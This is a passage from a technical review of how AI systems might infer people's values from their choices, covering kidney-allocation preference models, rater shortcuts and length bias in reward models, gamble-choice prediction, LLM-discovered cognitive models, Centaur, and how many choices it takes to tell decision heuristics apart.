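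Seven people ignored features on which the two patients differed only slightly. In hard cases, eight decided based on a single prominent feature and four gave each patient points. Some features also changed how much others mattered. For two people, child dependents mattered only if the children, or the patient, were young.

In the interviews, people described their own thinking, and their descriptions may be wrong. When the interviewers showed them five strategies, many said that assigning weights to features was closest to what they did, but they could rank the weights only roughly. During the interview, four of the 20 changed their minds about what mattered. The interviews therefore suggest which rules a model should be able to represent, but not which rule produced a given answer.

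### Learning a separate rule for each feature

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, built a model that can represent many of these rules. It assumes that a person first edits each feature and then combines the results in a fixed way:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \big[h_i(a_i) - h_i(b_i)\big]\Big)$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the two patients' values on feature $i$, and $h_i$ is the editing rule, which turns a value into a contribution to the score. The method learns each $h_i$ from the person's answers and requires only that it never switch between rising and falling. On a plot of $h_i$, a threshold appears as a step, and a feature the person ignores appears as a flat line. If each extra year of life matters less than the last, the curve levels off.

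Cousins and colleagues derive this form from four axioms about choices:

- The order in which the two options appear makes no difference.
- The probability of choosing A over C follows from the probabilities of choosing A over B and B over C.
- For any option and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, there is another option that it would beat with that probability.
- The effect of changing two features together follows from the effects of changing each one alone.

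The first three imply that every option has a score and that choices depend only on the difference between scores. The fourth splits the score into one part per feature. A weaker version of the fourth lets chosen features affect how the others count, as a child's age did for some interviewees.

Logistic regression also assumes that every $h_i$ is a straight line, so a fifth dependent adds as much as the first. Many of the interviewees' rules break this assumption. It further assumes that $\sigma$ is the Bradley-Terry curve, which follows if adding a third option never changes the relative odds of the first two.

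The axioms exclude some heuristics too. For example, suppose three patients are rated from 1 to 3 on three features, with A rated 3, 1, 2, B rated 2, 3, 1 and C rated 1, 2, 3. Someone who tallies features picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each time by two features to one. No set of scores can reproduce these choices, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A.

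Take-the-best, which decides by the first feature on which the options differ, raises a different problem. If three features each have values of 0, 1 or 2, weights of 9, 3 and 1 give exactly the same choices as take-the-best, because a one-point difference on one feature outweighs any differences on later ones. A model that uses these weights can therefore predict someone's choices perfectly but wrongly describe them as weighing all three features when they stopped at the first difference. The two decision algorithms implement the same planner, so we can't tell them apart from the answers alone.

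### Five dependents or one

A straight line misrepresents a rater who cares only whether a patient has any dependents. Suppose two patients are otherwise identical. If only one has dependents, the rater picks that patient 90% of the time. If both do, the rater picks each half the time. A logistic regression fitted to a very large number of these answers, divided equally among three kinds of pair, gives each dependent a value of about 0.25.

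| Dependents of the two patients | Rater picks the patient with more | Logistic regression predicts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 90% | 56% |
| 5 and 0 | 90% | 78% |
| 5 and 1 | 50% | 73% |

The model ranks five dependents above one, although the observer's data show that the rater is indifferent between them. More data would not help, because no straight line passes through these points.

The error matters most when there is a trade-off. Suppose the patient with one dependent would also gain a decade of life, worth 0.5 to the rater, so the rater would pick this patient 62% of the time. A linear model with the right value for the decade and 0.25 for each dependent would predict that the rater picks the patient with five dependents 62% of the time. The two-stage model avoids this mistake by giving one and five dependents the same contribution, $\ln 9$ or about 2.2, which fits all three pairs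 exactly.

### How well the two-stage model predicts

Cousins and colleagues tested their method on two existing sets of answers about kidney patients. One had 15 people with about 383 usable answers each, and the other had 40 people with about 330 each. They also simulated five raters who each gave 1,000 answers by following rules from the interviews. They fitted a separate model to each person, using 70% of the answers for training and the rest for testing. In the models of real people, one feature could change how the others counted.

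| Model | 15 people | 40 people | Simulated raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Bradley-Terry with scores from a neural network | 90% | 78% | 77% |
| Small neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Smooth curve for each feature | 87% | 84% | 88% |
| Decision tree (a sequence of yes-or-no questions) | 83% | 79% | 82% |

None of the other baselines beat the two-stage model, including a psychological model that also used people's response times. But on real people, logistic regression did practically as well. The test was unlikely to reveal thresholds, because the number of dependents, for example, only ranged from 0 to 2. With three values, a curve can differ from a straight line only in where it puts the middle value.

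People's inconsistency also limits how accurate any model can be. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) gave 404 other people the same kind of task in three to five sessions and repeated six of the pairs. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. If the people in Cousins and colleagues' data were similarly inconsistent, a model with 90% accuracy may have little room to improve.

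The simulated raters are a better test of whether the method finds the right rule, because the researchers know which rule each rater follows. One rater gave a point for having dependents, a point for more than six years of waiting and a point for gaining more years of life than the other patient, and then added random noise. The two-stage model predicted 76% of this rater's answers, against 74% for logistic regression, and its curves showed both thresholds. The model did better than logistic regression and the small neural network for every simulated rater except the one that used pure tallying. The cycle described above probably explains the exception.

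The two-stage model correctly predicted one real person's choices 78% of the time, compared with 76% for logistic regression. In the two-stage model, whether a patient had any dependents mattered far more to this person than how many, and years of life gained mattered only if the patient had no dependents. Logistic regression could not represent either pattern. This is a plausible account of how the person decided, but a gain of two percentage points is weak evidence for it, and nobody asked the person whether it was right.

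### Is a shortcut part of what someone wants?

Even a perfectly fitted curve does not show why it is flat between one dependent and five. The rater may believe, as one of the interviewees did, that the loss of a parent should not count for more when more children suffer it, in which case the flat curve belongs in the reward function. Or the rater may have had 60 pairs to get through and checked only whether the number was zero. The flat curve then belongs in the planner, and with more time the rater might have favoured the patient with five dependents. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* makes the same point about language models, where a nearly even split between two answers can mean that raters are indifferent or that they missed an important difference. The observer needs a normative assumption to choose between these readings.

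People may not trust a system that reaches its decisions differently from them, which is one reason to copy their rule. One interviewee said of AI systems, "They don't think like me." Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 150 Americans to compare three imaginary systems with equal accuracy. One could not explain its decisions, one explained them but reasoned in an unfamiliar way, and one reasoned like a thoughtful, informed person. About 87% could imagine situations in which they would prefer the third. A clear majority chose it in five of 16 areas, including moral advice, medical allocation and bail.

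The survey supports copying people's considered judgement more than their shortcuts. In questions about kidney allocation and self-driving cars, over a quarter of participants thought it essential that the system decide as they would "with sufficient time and information". More than half thought it essential or very desirable that it correct systematic errors or biases. However, describing the unfamiliar system as "foreign" may have put people off, and no participant used a real system.

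One reason to correct the rule is that people use heuristics to save effort, such as by not counting dependents, while a computer can count them with very little computation. Some people would welcome the correction. A few of the interviewees worried that their own experiences, such as being a parent, biased them, and hoped an AI system would be more objective.

*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) argues instead that AI systems should use their own heuristics to approximate the agreements that rational parties would reach. On this view, a heuristic's value depends on how well it approximates such an agreement and how much effort it saves, whether or not a particular rater uses it.

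Fatigue is another reason for correction, but it is hard to detect. In the study with repeated pairs, the more consistent half of participants tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues point out that these participants may have been getting tired, in which case a model should learn from their earlier answers, or they may have worked out what they cared about, in which case it should learn from the later ones. Their consistency does not rule out fatigue, because a tired person who always falls back on the same feature would also be consistent.

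### Evidence that could separate the two

An experimenter could show a rested rater the same pairs again, with plenty of time and the number of dependents clearly visible. If the rater still treats a patient with five dependents the same as a patient with one, the rule looks more like a value. If the rater now favours the patient with five, it looks more like a shortcut.

Knowing what the rater looked at would also help. Keswani and colleagues suggest tracking raters' eye movements or using an information board, which hides each fact until the rater chooses to reveal it. This could distinguish someone who weighs every feature from someone who stops at the first difference, even if their answers are identical. It would not show whether the rule reflects the rater's values, because people also skip facts they consider irrelevant.

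The most direct method is to show people the rule and ask if they endorse it. Keswani and colleagues give the example of a hiring manager who says they value a range of educational backgrounds but keeps choosing graduates of elite universities. The system would point out the conflict and ask whether to change the model or the decision. People's willingness to delegate is also informative. The same paper cites a study in which military medics would hand decisions to a colleague who took somewhat more or less personal risk than they did, but medics who ignored group membership often refused to delegate to someone who favored their own group. The medics seem to have treated impartiality as a value and the exact level of risk as a matter of style.

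All of these tests assume that a rested or reflective answer counts for more than a quick one. But reflection can create a preference instead of revealing one, as may have happened with the four interviewees who changed their minds while explaining themselves.

How much to correct raters' judgements also depends on why the raters are being asked. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for these judgements, which can extend the designers' own judgement, provide evidence about some fact, or carry authority of their own. Correcting a known error improves a judgement used as evidence, but it overrules raters who have the authority to decide. Coyne recommends separating the aspects of a judgement and treating each according to its role. A designer could then correct raters' mistakes about medical facts without changing how much they care about dependents.

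### Shortcuts in training language models

Raters who compare two chatbot answers also use shortcuts. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that raters who are tired, careless or unable to judge the content may assume that longer answers are better. It calls learning a model of the relevant human biases, which Shah and colleagues tried to do, an ambitious approach. Researchers more often pick one suspect feature, such as length, and try to remove its influence on the reward model.

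It is hard to know how much of the influence of answer length to remove. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), the scores from a standard Bradley-Terry reward model had a correlation of 0.53 with answer length, even though the training data contained no explicit preference for length. Training can therefore produce a shortcut that the raters did not use. But raters sometimes have good reasons to want a longer answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work by Bu and colleagues on two methods that reduce the effect of length. Both made the reward model worse at predicting raters' preferences overall, and more than doubled its failures on questions where raters favoured the longer answer. Corrections can also go too far. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that some reward models had come to prefer short wrong answers to correct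 ones.

Human distortions may even be useful in training. Chicago Booth's *AI Works Better When It’s a Little Bit Human* describes research on two broad ways of aligning language models, the more successful of which reflected human biases about probability. Its better performance does not show that people endorse those biases.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* reports the largest measured effect, using a method that gives less weight to judgements that a language model rates as biased. In its main test, which covered 29 kinds of bias, simulated raters preferred the biased answer three times out of four. The model trained with this method chose the correct answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% for the original model and 1.8% for one trained with a fixed rationality constant. When the raters preferred the biased answer half the time, the model trained with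 this method scored 82.7% and the one trained with the fixed constant scored 47.9%.

These gains depended on how well the language model could recognise each bias. For the 21 biases it detected with more than 85% accuracy, the share of correct answers rose by over 80 percentage points compared with the fixed constant. For the four it detected with less than 55% accuracy, the share rose by at most one point. The gains could be much smaller with real raters, who may make fewer of these mistakes or make them in ways that are harder to recognise.

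The paper acknowledges that it is paternalistic to reinterpret what people say they prefer, but defends this on the grounds that it does so only where long-running psychological research has found that people choose less rationally. This defence works well for its example of Linda, a woman whom most people judge more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. That judgment can't be correct, whatever anyone values, so correcting it overrides nobody's wishes. But there is no such proof that a patient with five dependents should come before a patient with one.

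## What do large records of human choices reveal, and does theory still help?

The kidney studies fitted a model to each person from a few hundred answers. Other researchers pool the choices of thousands of people and let a computer search for the decision algorithm. With enough data, psychological theory might become unnecessary, because a flexible neural network could find both the regularities psychologists know about and others they have missed.

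Much of this work uses choices between gambles. Researchers know every outcome and probability, and they can reasonably assume that people want more money, so they can concentrate on how people decide.

### Starting a network from a theory

In the late 2010s, the standard public datasets were small. One contained 90 pairs of gambles, and an ordinary neural network trained on its human choices had a typical error of 27 percentage points when predicting how many people would choose each gamble. A psychological theory called BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools) had a typical error of 10 points. Under BEAST, a person chooses gamble A over gamble B if

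$$[\mathrm{BEV}_A - \mathrm{BEV}_B] + [\mathrm{ST}_A - \mathrm{ST}_B] + e > 0$$

Here $\mathrm{BEV}$ is the person's best estimate of a gamble's expected value, $e$ is random noise, and $\mathrm{ST}$ comes from imagining a few outcomes with the help of mental "sampling tools". Suppose A pays 27 dollars for certain, and B pays 25 dollars with probability 0.9 and 92 dollars with probability 0.1. B has the higher expected value, at 31.70 dollars, but the tools disagree:

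- Assuming the worst outcome favours A, by 27 to 25.
- Treating all outcomes as equally likely favours B, by 58.50 to 27.
- Looking only at whether an outcome is a gain or a loss gives a tie.
- Avoiding immediate regret favours A, which pays more nine times in ten.

Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, used this theory as a starting point for a network. They generated about 100,000 new pairs of gambles, calculated BEAST's prediction for each, and trained the network to reproduce these predictions. They then trained it further on real choices, using very small adjustments so that it would keep most of what it had learned. The network's typical error on the small dataset fell to 7 points.

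To test whether the theory would still help with more data, Bourgin and colleagues collected choices13k, a dataset of 242,879 human judgements on 13,006 pairs of gambles. Starting a network from BEAST greatly reduced the data it needed but made almost no difference to its final accuracy. With 1% of the training data, or about 100 pairs, the network that started from BEAST had a typical error of 13 points, compared with 20 for a network that started from random weights. With all of the roughly 10,400 training pairs, both had an error of 9.7 points.

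Some of the remaining error was unavoidable because an average of only 16 people judged each pair, each in a block of five choices. If a population is evenly split, the share observed in a sample this size will typically be off by about 6 percentage points when every choice is independent, and by about 12 when each person repeats the same choice. Noise this large could hide a small benefit from the theory.

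The networks also predict only the share of people who choose each gamble. If 60% choose A, it could be that each person chooses A 60% of the time, or that 60% of people always choose it. These two populations would need different models of what people want or how they decide, but a network that predicted 60% would be equally accurate for both.

### Theory as an ingredient

A theory can also supply a model with inputs. In *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning*, Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2019) describe a competition to predict choices in 60 new gamble problems, with data on 210 others for training. They measured a model's accuracy by how many people one would have to observe before their average choice predicted the next person's choice better than the model did.

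| Entry | Equivalent number of people | Rank among 20 entries |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning with BEAST | 23.7 | 1 |
| Best entry based on theory alone | 22.7 | 2 |
| Only entry without behavioural theory | 15.2 | 16 |

The winning entry, from Bourgin and colleagues, used BEAST's predictions as an input, along with separate features for the tendencies that BEAST combines. Removing either the predictions or the features made it less accurate. However, it did not predict significantly better than the best theory that used no machine learning.

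The choice of theory mattered more. Plonsky and colleagues compared BEAST with the better-known cumulative prospect theory, using only problems in which people knew the probabilities and received no feedback. This should have put BEAST at a disadvantage, because its main assumptions concern the effects of feedback. BEAST still predicted choices as accurately as observing 15 people would, compared with about 7 for the better version of prospect theory. An observer who builds a famous bias into a planner may therefore be using a fairly poor description of how people choose.

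The final version of the work, *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2025), tests the winning model on two large datasets. The model predicted choices better than neural networks trained on extensive data and better than dozens of behavioural models. It also generalised well to new experimental settings.

This seems to conflict with Bourgin and colleagues' finding that the benefit of theory disappears in a large sample, but the two methods use theory differently. A network that starts from BEAST can gradually replace what it learned from the theory as it trains on more human choices, whereas a model that receives BEAST's predictions as an input can use them throughout. Theory is also likely to help most on problems unlike those in the training data.

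*Using Machine Learning to Create an Adaptable, Scalable, and Interpretable Behavioral Model* keeps the theory, BEAST, as the whole model and rewrites it as a differentiable function so that gradient descent can fit its parameters to data. On the largest public dataset of choices under uncertainty, the fitted model predicted about as well as deep neural networks, and its parameters still have psychological meaning.

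### Learning the curves inside a theory

Peterson and colleagues used choices13k in 2021 to compare theories of risky choice. Prospect theory values a gamble as

$$V = \sum_i \pi(p_i)\, v(x_i)$$

where $v$ converts money into subjective value and $\pi$ converts probabilities into decision weights. Earlier researchers had chosen formulas for these two curves. Peterson and colleagues let neural networks learn their shapes, then relaxed the theory step by step to see which restrictions were costing accuracy. Their best model, the Mixture of Theories, has more than one version of each curve and varies their influence with the gambles on offer.

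*Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) quotes errors for two of these models, equivalent to about 14 percentage points for prospect theory with learned curves and 11 for the Mixture of Theories. So even with the best possible curves, prospect theory was missing something systematic.

This work comes closest to reward inference of any in this section, because $v$ describes how much people value different amounts of money. But a single choice isn't enough to separate $v$ from $\pi$. Suppose someone is indifferent between 50 dollars for certain and a 50% chance of 120 dollars. If they treat the probability accurately, 50 dollars must be worth half as much to them as 120, which is a fact about what they want. If they instead value money in proportion to its amount, they must be treating the 50% chance as about 42%,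 which is a mistake.

More gambles can separate the two curves if each curve stays the same from one gamble to the next. The Mixture of Theories predicts better partly because it lets the curves change between gambles, but this makes it harder to interpret any one curve as a measure of what people want.

Some of what a network learns from a large online dataset may reflect inattentive participants rather than how people weigh risks. Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, compared models trained on the online dataset choices13k with models trained on a laboratory study. When one gamble was clearly worse than the other, the online participants' choices were closer to an even split, and the researchers suspected that these participants were choosing more randomly. When the researchers added this kind of noise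 to a network trained on the laboratory data, it predicted the online choices better than any other model that had not been trained on choices13k.

### Language models that write decision algorithms

A trained network has thousands of weights that nobody can read as a psychological theory. In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) instead used a language model to write candidate decision algorithms as short computer programs. Their data came from simple learning games in which people, rats or fruit flies repeatedly chose between options whose rewards changed over time. The human players had four options.

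For the human data, the search works as follows:

1. The researchers supply a simple program. It takes the player's last choice, the reward it earned and a memory of earlier rounds, and returns an updated memory and a probability for each possible next choice.
2. A language model reads some of the best programs so far and writes a new one.
3. For each player, the computer finds the parameter values, such as a learning rate, that best fit half of that player's sessions.
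4. The computer scores the program on the other half, then swaps the halves and repeats the process.
5. It averages the scores over players, discards programs that fail to run, and keeps the best ones as examples for step 2.
6. After many rounds, the researchers test the best program on players whose data they had not used in the search.

The program is a decision algorithm that all the players share, and the parameters describe how each player runs it. The score for a player who makes $T$ choices is

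$$\exp\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln P(c_t \mid h_t)\Big)$$

where $c_t$ is the choice in round $t$ and $h_t$ is everything that happened before it. This is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the program gave to the player's actual choices. Guessing among four options would score 25%.

For all three species, the best programs predicted choices better than the best models scientists had written by hand. Recurrent neural networks, which are good at learning from sequences, did slightly better than the programs.

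### What the programs contain

The programs that predict best can be long and repetitive. Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues therefore added a second search in *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (2026). A language model tries to simplify the programs, and the search rejects any version whose accuracy falls below a set minimum. The strictest minimum required a program to keep 90% of the improvement over the handwritten model, and the loosest required half.

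In the human game, the most accurate programs scored 5.8 percentage points above the handwritten model and 0.9 points below the recurrent network. By a standard estimate of the effort needed to understand code, the most accurate programs across all the datasets were about 13 times as complex as the handwritten ones, while the simplest were 59% as complex. Of the 58 programs tested, 54 predicted significantly better than the handwritten model.

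The human programs also suggested a different account of learning. In standard models, a player adjusts the value $V$ of an option partway towards each new reward $r$:

$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,(r - V)$$

Suppose an option's value starts at 50 and the learning rate $\alpha$ is 0.5. If the option gives 90 points and then 40, its value rises to 70 and then falls to 55. If it gives 10 and then 40, its value ends at 35. A high reward two rounds ago therefore makes the player more likely to choose the option again.

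In the simplified account, the player remembers only the option's latest reward, so its value is 40 in both cases. The values of the other options drift towards a running average of recent rewards, which is higher after the 90 than after the 10. A high reward two rounds ago therefore makes the player more likely to switch. Kasenberg and colleagues went back to the data and found that people were indeed more likely to repeat a choice when its latest reward was high, but more likely to switch when its earlier rewards were high.

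In two of the simplified programs, a single different choice also resets the player's habit of repeating an option. Standard models predict that the longer a person's previous run on an option, the more likely they are to return to it. In the data, beyond a certain length, longer runs made a return less likely.

These checks are stronger evidence than the accuracy scores, because they test specific predictions that the standard model gets wrong. But they still use the data that produced the programs. Kasenberg and colleagues describe the programs as candidate hypotheses and propose testing them with new kinds of experiment, because a program may not match the process in the brain.

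*Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* uses theory to set the overall structure of its model and neural networks to learn the functions inside it.

### Two studies from November 2026

A search that rewards accuracy can produce programs that predict well by using information they shouldn't have. Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, point out that a program might read the choice it is supposed to predict, or use outcomes the person had not yet seen. Their system tests for this by altering later data and checking whether earlier predictions change. It also looks for redundant parameters, such as two that rise and fall together across people, and uses a language model to simplify the program.

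They tested the system on a planning game, a learning game and a memory test, and scored programs on people whose data was not used in the search. A program's score falls as its predictions become more accurate and rises with extra parameters, so lower is better. Searches began with either a standard psychological model or a blank one. The search scores below are averages over five runs.

| Task | Standard model | Search from a blank start | Search from the standard model |
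|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 255.2 | 240.5 | 221.3 |
| Learning | 76.1 | 70.6 | 74.5 |
| Memory | 61.8 | 52.0 | 56.0 |

On average, both kinds of search improved on the standard model in every task, although in the learning game at least one run that began from the standard model ended slightly worse. Starting from the standard model helped only in the planning game, which has two stages and lets players work out which first choice is likely to lead to a good second one. A search that tries only 200 programs may be unlikely to discover this structure by itself. In the other tasks, starting from the standard model seems to have kept the search close to a worse answer.

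When Kwon and colleagues removed the checks for cheating, the programs tended to break the rules, and their parameters were less consistently related to separate measures of people's cognition. A good score was therefore not enough to show that a program described how people think.

In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied mistakes in visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. They gave a language model a program for the correct rule and one wrong answer, and asked it to change a few lines so the program would produce that answer. They ran each edited program and kept it only if its output matched the wrong answer exactly.

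This worked for 49.1% of the 7,402 wrong attempts they analysed. The programs were also simpler than the correct rules. For one set of puzzles, they were 19% shorter on average, while programs edited in the same way to produce the correct answer were 5% shorter. People may therefore settle for simpler rules when the right one is hard to find. The researchers found similar tendencies in AI models' mistakes.

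The method explains answers after seeing them, which is easier than predicting them. Typically, two different programs reproduced the same wrong answer. Fewer than a quarter of the explained attempts had programs that fitted even one of the puzzle's examples. Someone who had studied the examples would be unlikely to adopt a rule that fitted none of them, so many of these programs probably describe a slip in carrying out a rule, or something the person never thought of.

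In 1.7% of the explained attempts, the program fitted every example but still gave the "wrong" answer. These people may have reasoned well and found a different rule from the puzzle designer's. Calling their answers mistakes assumes that the designer's rule is the correct one, which is a small example of a normative assumption.

### Centaur and the dispute over its accuracy

Centaur is a language model that predicts choices without producing a readable decision algorithm. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) made Centaur by training Meta's Llama 3.1 to predict participants' responses in written transcripts of 160 psychology experiments. The transcripts contain 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people.

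Centaur assigned an average probability (geometric mean) of 64% to the actual responses of participants who were not in its training data. The average was 56% for Llama without this training and 57% for models that psychologists had designed for the particular experiments. Centaur did better than the specialised model in all but one of the experiments that had one.

Centaur also predicted choices well when the experiments were changed. Its training data included games with two options and games with more than three, but none with three. In a new three-option game, it gave people's choices an average probability of 66%, compared with 38% for the specialised model and 33% for guessing. Binz and colleagues regard Centaur's breadth as a step towards a single theory of the mind, and suggest that researchers can use the model to develop such theories.

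Critics dispute that good predictions amount to an explanation. Zhu and colleagues argue that Centaur offers little insight into the processes behind people's choices. Kasenberg and colleagues think researchers might eventually extract an explanation from a large network like Centaur, but call this somewhat speculative. For reward inference, Centaur is like a rough version of the complete table of behaviour in Christiano's essay. It can predict people's choices but does not identify which ones are mistakes.

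Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cross-Centaur* that Centaur's training data do not link the same person across experiments, so it could not learn directly whether someone who takes risks in one task also does so in another. The researchers recorded 591 people doing several tasks each and trained a model to predict a person's behaviour in one task from their behaviour in another. This model predicted behaviour better than Centaur, both within and across tasks.

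In these tests, Centaur also did worse than ordinary language models in some areas. Where people had to weigh risks, rewards and delays, its average error score was 1.069, compared with 1.031 and 1.025 for two versions of Qwen3, a language model not trained on human choices. Centaur did better in the games about learning from rewards. Training on many experiments therefore improved predictions for some new tasks and slightly worsened them for others.

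A practical defence of Centaur is that it can show where a readable theory falls short. In *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025) looked for choices that Centaur predicted well but a simple program predicted badly. They gave these choices and the program's code to another language model, asked it for a better program, and repeated this five times.

The participants judged which of two products was better from the approvals of four experts, whose reliability ranged from 90% down to 60%. Suppose the best expert approves only of product A and the other three approve only of product B. Someone who uses take-the-best picks A, and someone who adds up the approvals weighted by reliability picks B, by 2.1 to 0.9. One of the best programs gave the top expert extra weight, by an amount that varied between people, so it could represent either strategy or a mixture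 of the two. After a penalty for its number of parameters, it predicted choices slightly better than Centaur, which had helped to find this explanation but did not itself provide it.

Zhu and colleagues tried to get an explanation directly from the language model. They rewarded a small model for writing out its reasoning and then correctly predicting the share of people who would choose each gamble. It predicted about as well as a model trained the way Centaur was. When they replaced the human choices with those of a simulated agent that always maximised expected value, the written reasoning changed to match, so it reflects the data. But the model was rewarded for its predictions, and a plausible account of people's reasoning may not describe how they actually reasoned.

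### Do language models expect people to be too rational?

An assistant that uses a language model to interpret people takes on that model's assumptions about how they decide. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu and colleagues compared several leading models of 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, with a large dataset of human choices. Both when simulating people and when predicting their choices, the models gave answers that followed expected value, the average payoff of each gamble, more closely than people's choices did.

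People make a similar assumption about each other. When Liu and colleagues asked the models to infer someone's preferences from their choices, the models' answers correlated strongly with those of human judges. A model's inferences about preferences can therefore match people's even if the model is wrong about how people choose. Evans and colleagues' tests against human judges carried the same risk.

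Evidence on newer models is indirect. Asano and colleagues found that Qwen3 predicted people's choices much less accurately when it reasoned before answering. For the smaller version, the error score in tasks about risks, rewards and delays rose from 1.031 to 1.522. We would expect this if the model worked out the best choice and predicted that people would make it, but the score does not show the direction of the errors. Zhu and colleagues found that training on human choices made their model mention psychological factors and biases more often, which suggests that it had given them too little weight before.

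Both studies used small, freely available models, so the strongest models of late 2026 may not make the same mistake. The results suggest that greater reasoning ability will not necessarily correct it, and that training on records of real choices can help.

### From predicting choices to inferring rewards

None of these studies infers an individual's unknown reward function and checks whether it is right. Bourgin, Plonsky, Binz, Asano, Zhu and their colleagues predict choices. Peterson and colleagues estimate how people in general value money, but have no independent measure of that value. Castro, Kasenberg, Kwon and their colleagues search for decision algorithms in games whose rewards they already know. LeGris and colleagues assume everyone is trying to solve the puzzle.

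Even so, the programs could help with reward inference. They are planners learned from tasks with known rewards, so an observer could use them to infer unknown rewards, as in Shah and colleagues' known-rewards method. Earlier simulations suggest that an accurate program can improve the inferred rewards.

The human learning game shows how an observer's conclusions about what a person likes could depend on the program the observer assumes. Suppose the options paid out snacks instead of points, and the observer wanted to know which snacks the person likes. Under the standard learning rule, getting a favourite snack from an option two rounds ago makes the person more likely to choose that option again, but under the rule that Kasenberg and colleagues found, it makes them more likely to switch. An observer who saw the person switch and assumed the standard rule could conclude that they disliked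 their favourite snack.

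## How many choices does it take to tell one decision algorithm from another?

Large datasets can show which decision algorithms are common, but an assistant that helps one person may see only a few dozen of that person's choices. Whether those are enough to tell which algorithm the person uses depends mostly on which choices they are.

### Three cues and 27 patterns

Suppose someone is choosing between two flats. They compare the rent, the commute and the noise, which matter to them in that order. Psychologists call these pieces of information cues. Each cue can favour flat A, favour flat B or be neutral, so there are 27 possible patterns. An observer knows the order of the cues and wants to know whether the person uses take-the-best, which decides by the first cue that isn't neutral, or tallying, which picks the flat that more cues favour.

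| Pattern | Number of patterns | Take-the-best picks | Tallying picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent favours one flat, commute and noise favour the other | 2 | The flat with the better rent | The other flat |
| One cue favours each flat and one is neutral | 6 | The flat with the more important cue | Either, by guessing |
| All three cues are neutral | 1 | Either, by guessing | Either, by guessing |
| Any other pattern | 18 | The same flat as tallying | The same flat as take-the-best |

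Suppose the person uses take-the-best, but slips and picks the wrong flat 10% of the time, whatever the pattern. On the two opposed patterns, they pick the flat with the better rent with probability 0.9, and someone who tallies would do so with probability 0.1. Each time they pick that flat, the odds in favour of take-the-best are multiplied by 9, and each slip divides them by 9. On the six patterns where someone who tallies would guess, a choice that fits take-the-best multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and a slip multiplies them by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The other 19 patterns leave the odds unchanged.

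Because the odds multiply, their logarithms add up. The average gain in log odds per question is

- $0.9 \ln 9 - 0.1 \ln 9 = 1.758$ for an opposed pattern;
- $0.9 \ln 1.8 + 0.1 \ln 0.2 = 0.368$ for a pattern where tallying guesses;
- $(2 \times 1.758 + 6 \times 0.368)/27 = 0.212$ for a pattern picked at random.

An observer who starts with even odds and wants to reach 100 to 1 needs to gain $\ln 100 = 4.605$ in total. That takes $4.605/0.212$, or about 22 random questions on average. If the observer asks only about the opposed patterns, it takes $4.605/1.758 = 2.6$, or about three questions. With a slip rate of 25%, these figures rise to 66 and eight questions.

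With so few questions, the result depends heavily on luck. Three opposed questions give odds of 729 to 1 if the person never slips, but there is a 27% chance of at least one slip, and the observer then has to ask more questions. A set of 22 random questions has an 18% chance of containing no opposed pattern.

### A weighted sum that never disagrees with take-the-best

Now suppose the person adds up all three cues, giving rent a weight of 4, commute 2 and noise 1. Whichever flat has the better rent gains 4 points, and the other two cues can give its rival at most 3. If the rents are equal, the commute outweighs the noise. So this person picks the same flat as a take-the-best user on every pattern. If both make errors equally often on each pattern, no number of these choices can distinguish the two algorithms. The same is true for weights of 100, 10 and 1, or any others where each weight is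 greater than the sum of the later ones.

For reward inference, the observer most needs to know the weights, because they determine which trade-offs the person would accept. Suppose a new flat is worse on rent by the usual amount but better on commute by three times the usual amount, and value grows in proportion. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, the flat gains 6 points on commute and loses 4 on rent, so it is better overall. With weights of 100, 10 and 1, it gains 30 and loses 100, so it is worse overall. An assistant that had learned from the 27 patterns would have no basis for recommending the flat or advising against it. If the person uses take-the-best, their choices contain no trade-offs to learn from, because the person never compares a gain on one cue with a loss on another.

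The observer can learn more by varying how much the options differ. If the person accepts the higher rent once the commute is short enough, the point where they switch gives the ratio of the two weights. If they never accept it, they may be using take-the-best, or they may weigh rent so heavily that no commute on offer is short enough to make up for it.

Slips can also help if they are more common when the options are close. Under Boltzmann rationality with a constant of 0.5, someone with weights of 4, 2 and 1 picks the better flat 97% of the time when all three cues favour it, but only 62% of the time when rent favours it and the other cues don't. Someone using take-the-best decides by rent in both cases, so we would expect the same slip rate in both. Repeating the questions could therefore reveal the weights, if the observer is right about what causes slips.

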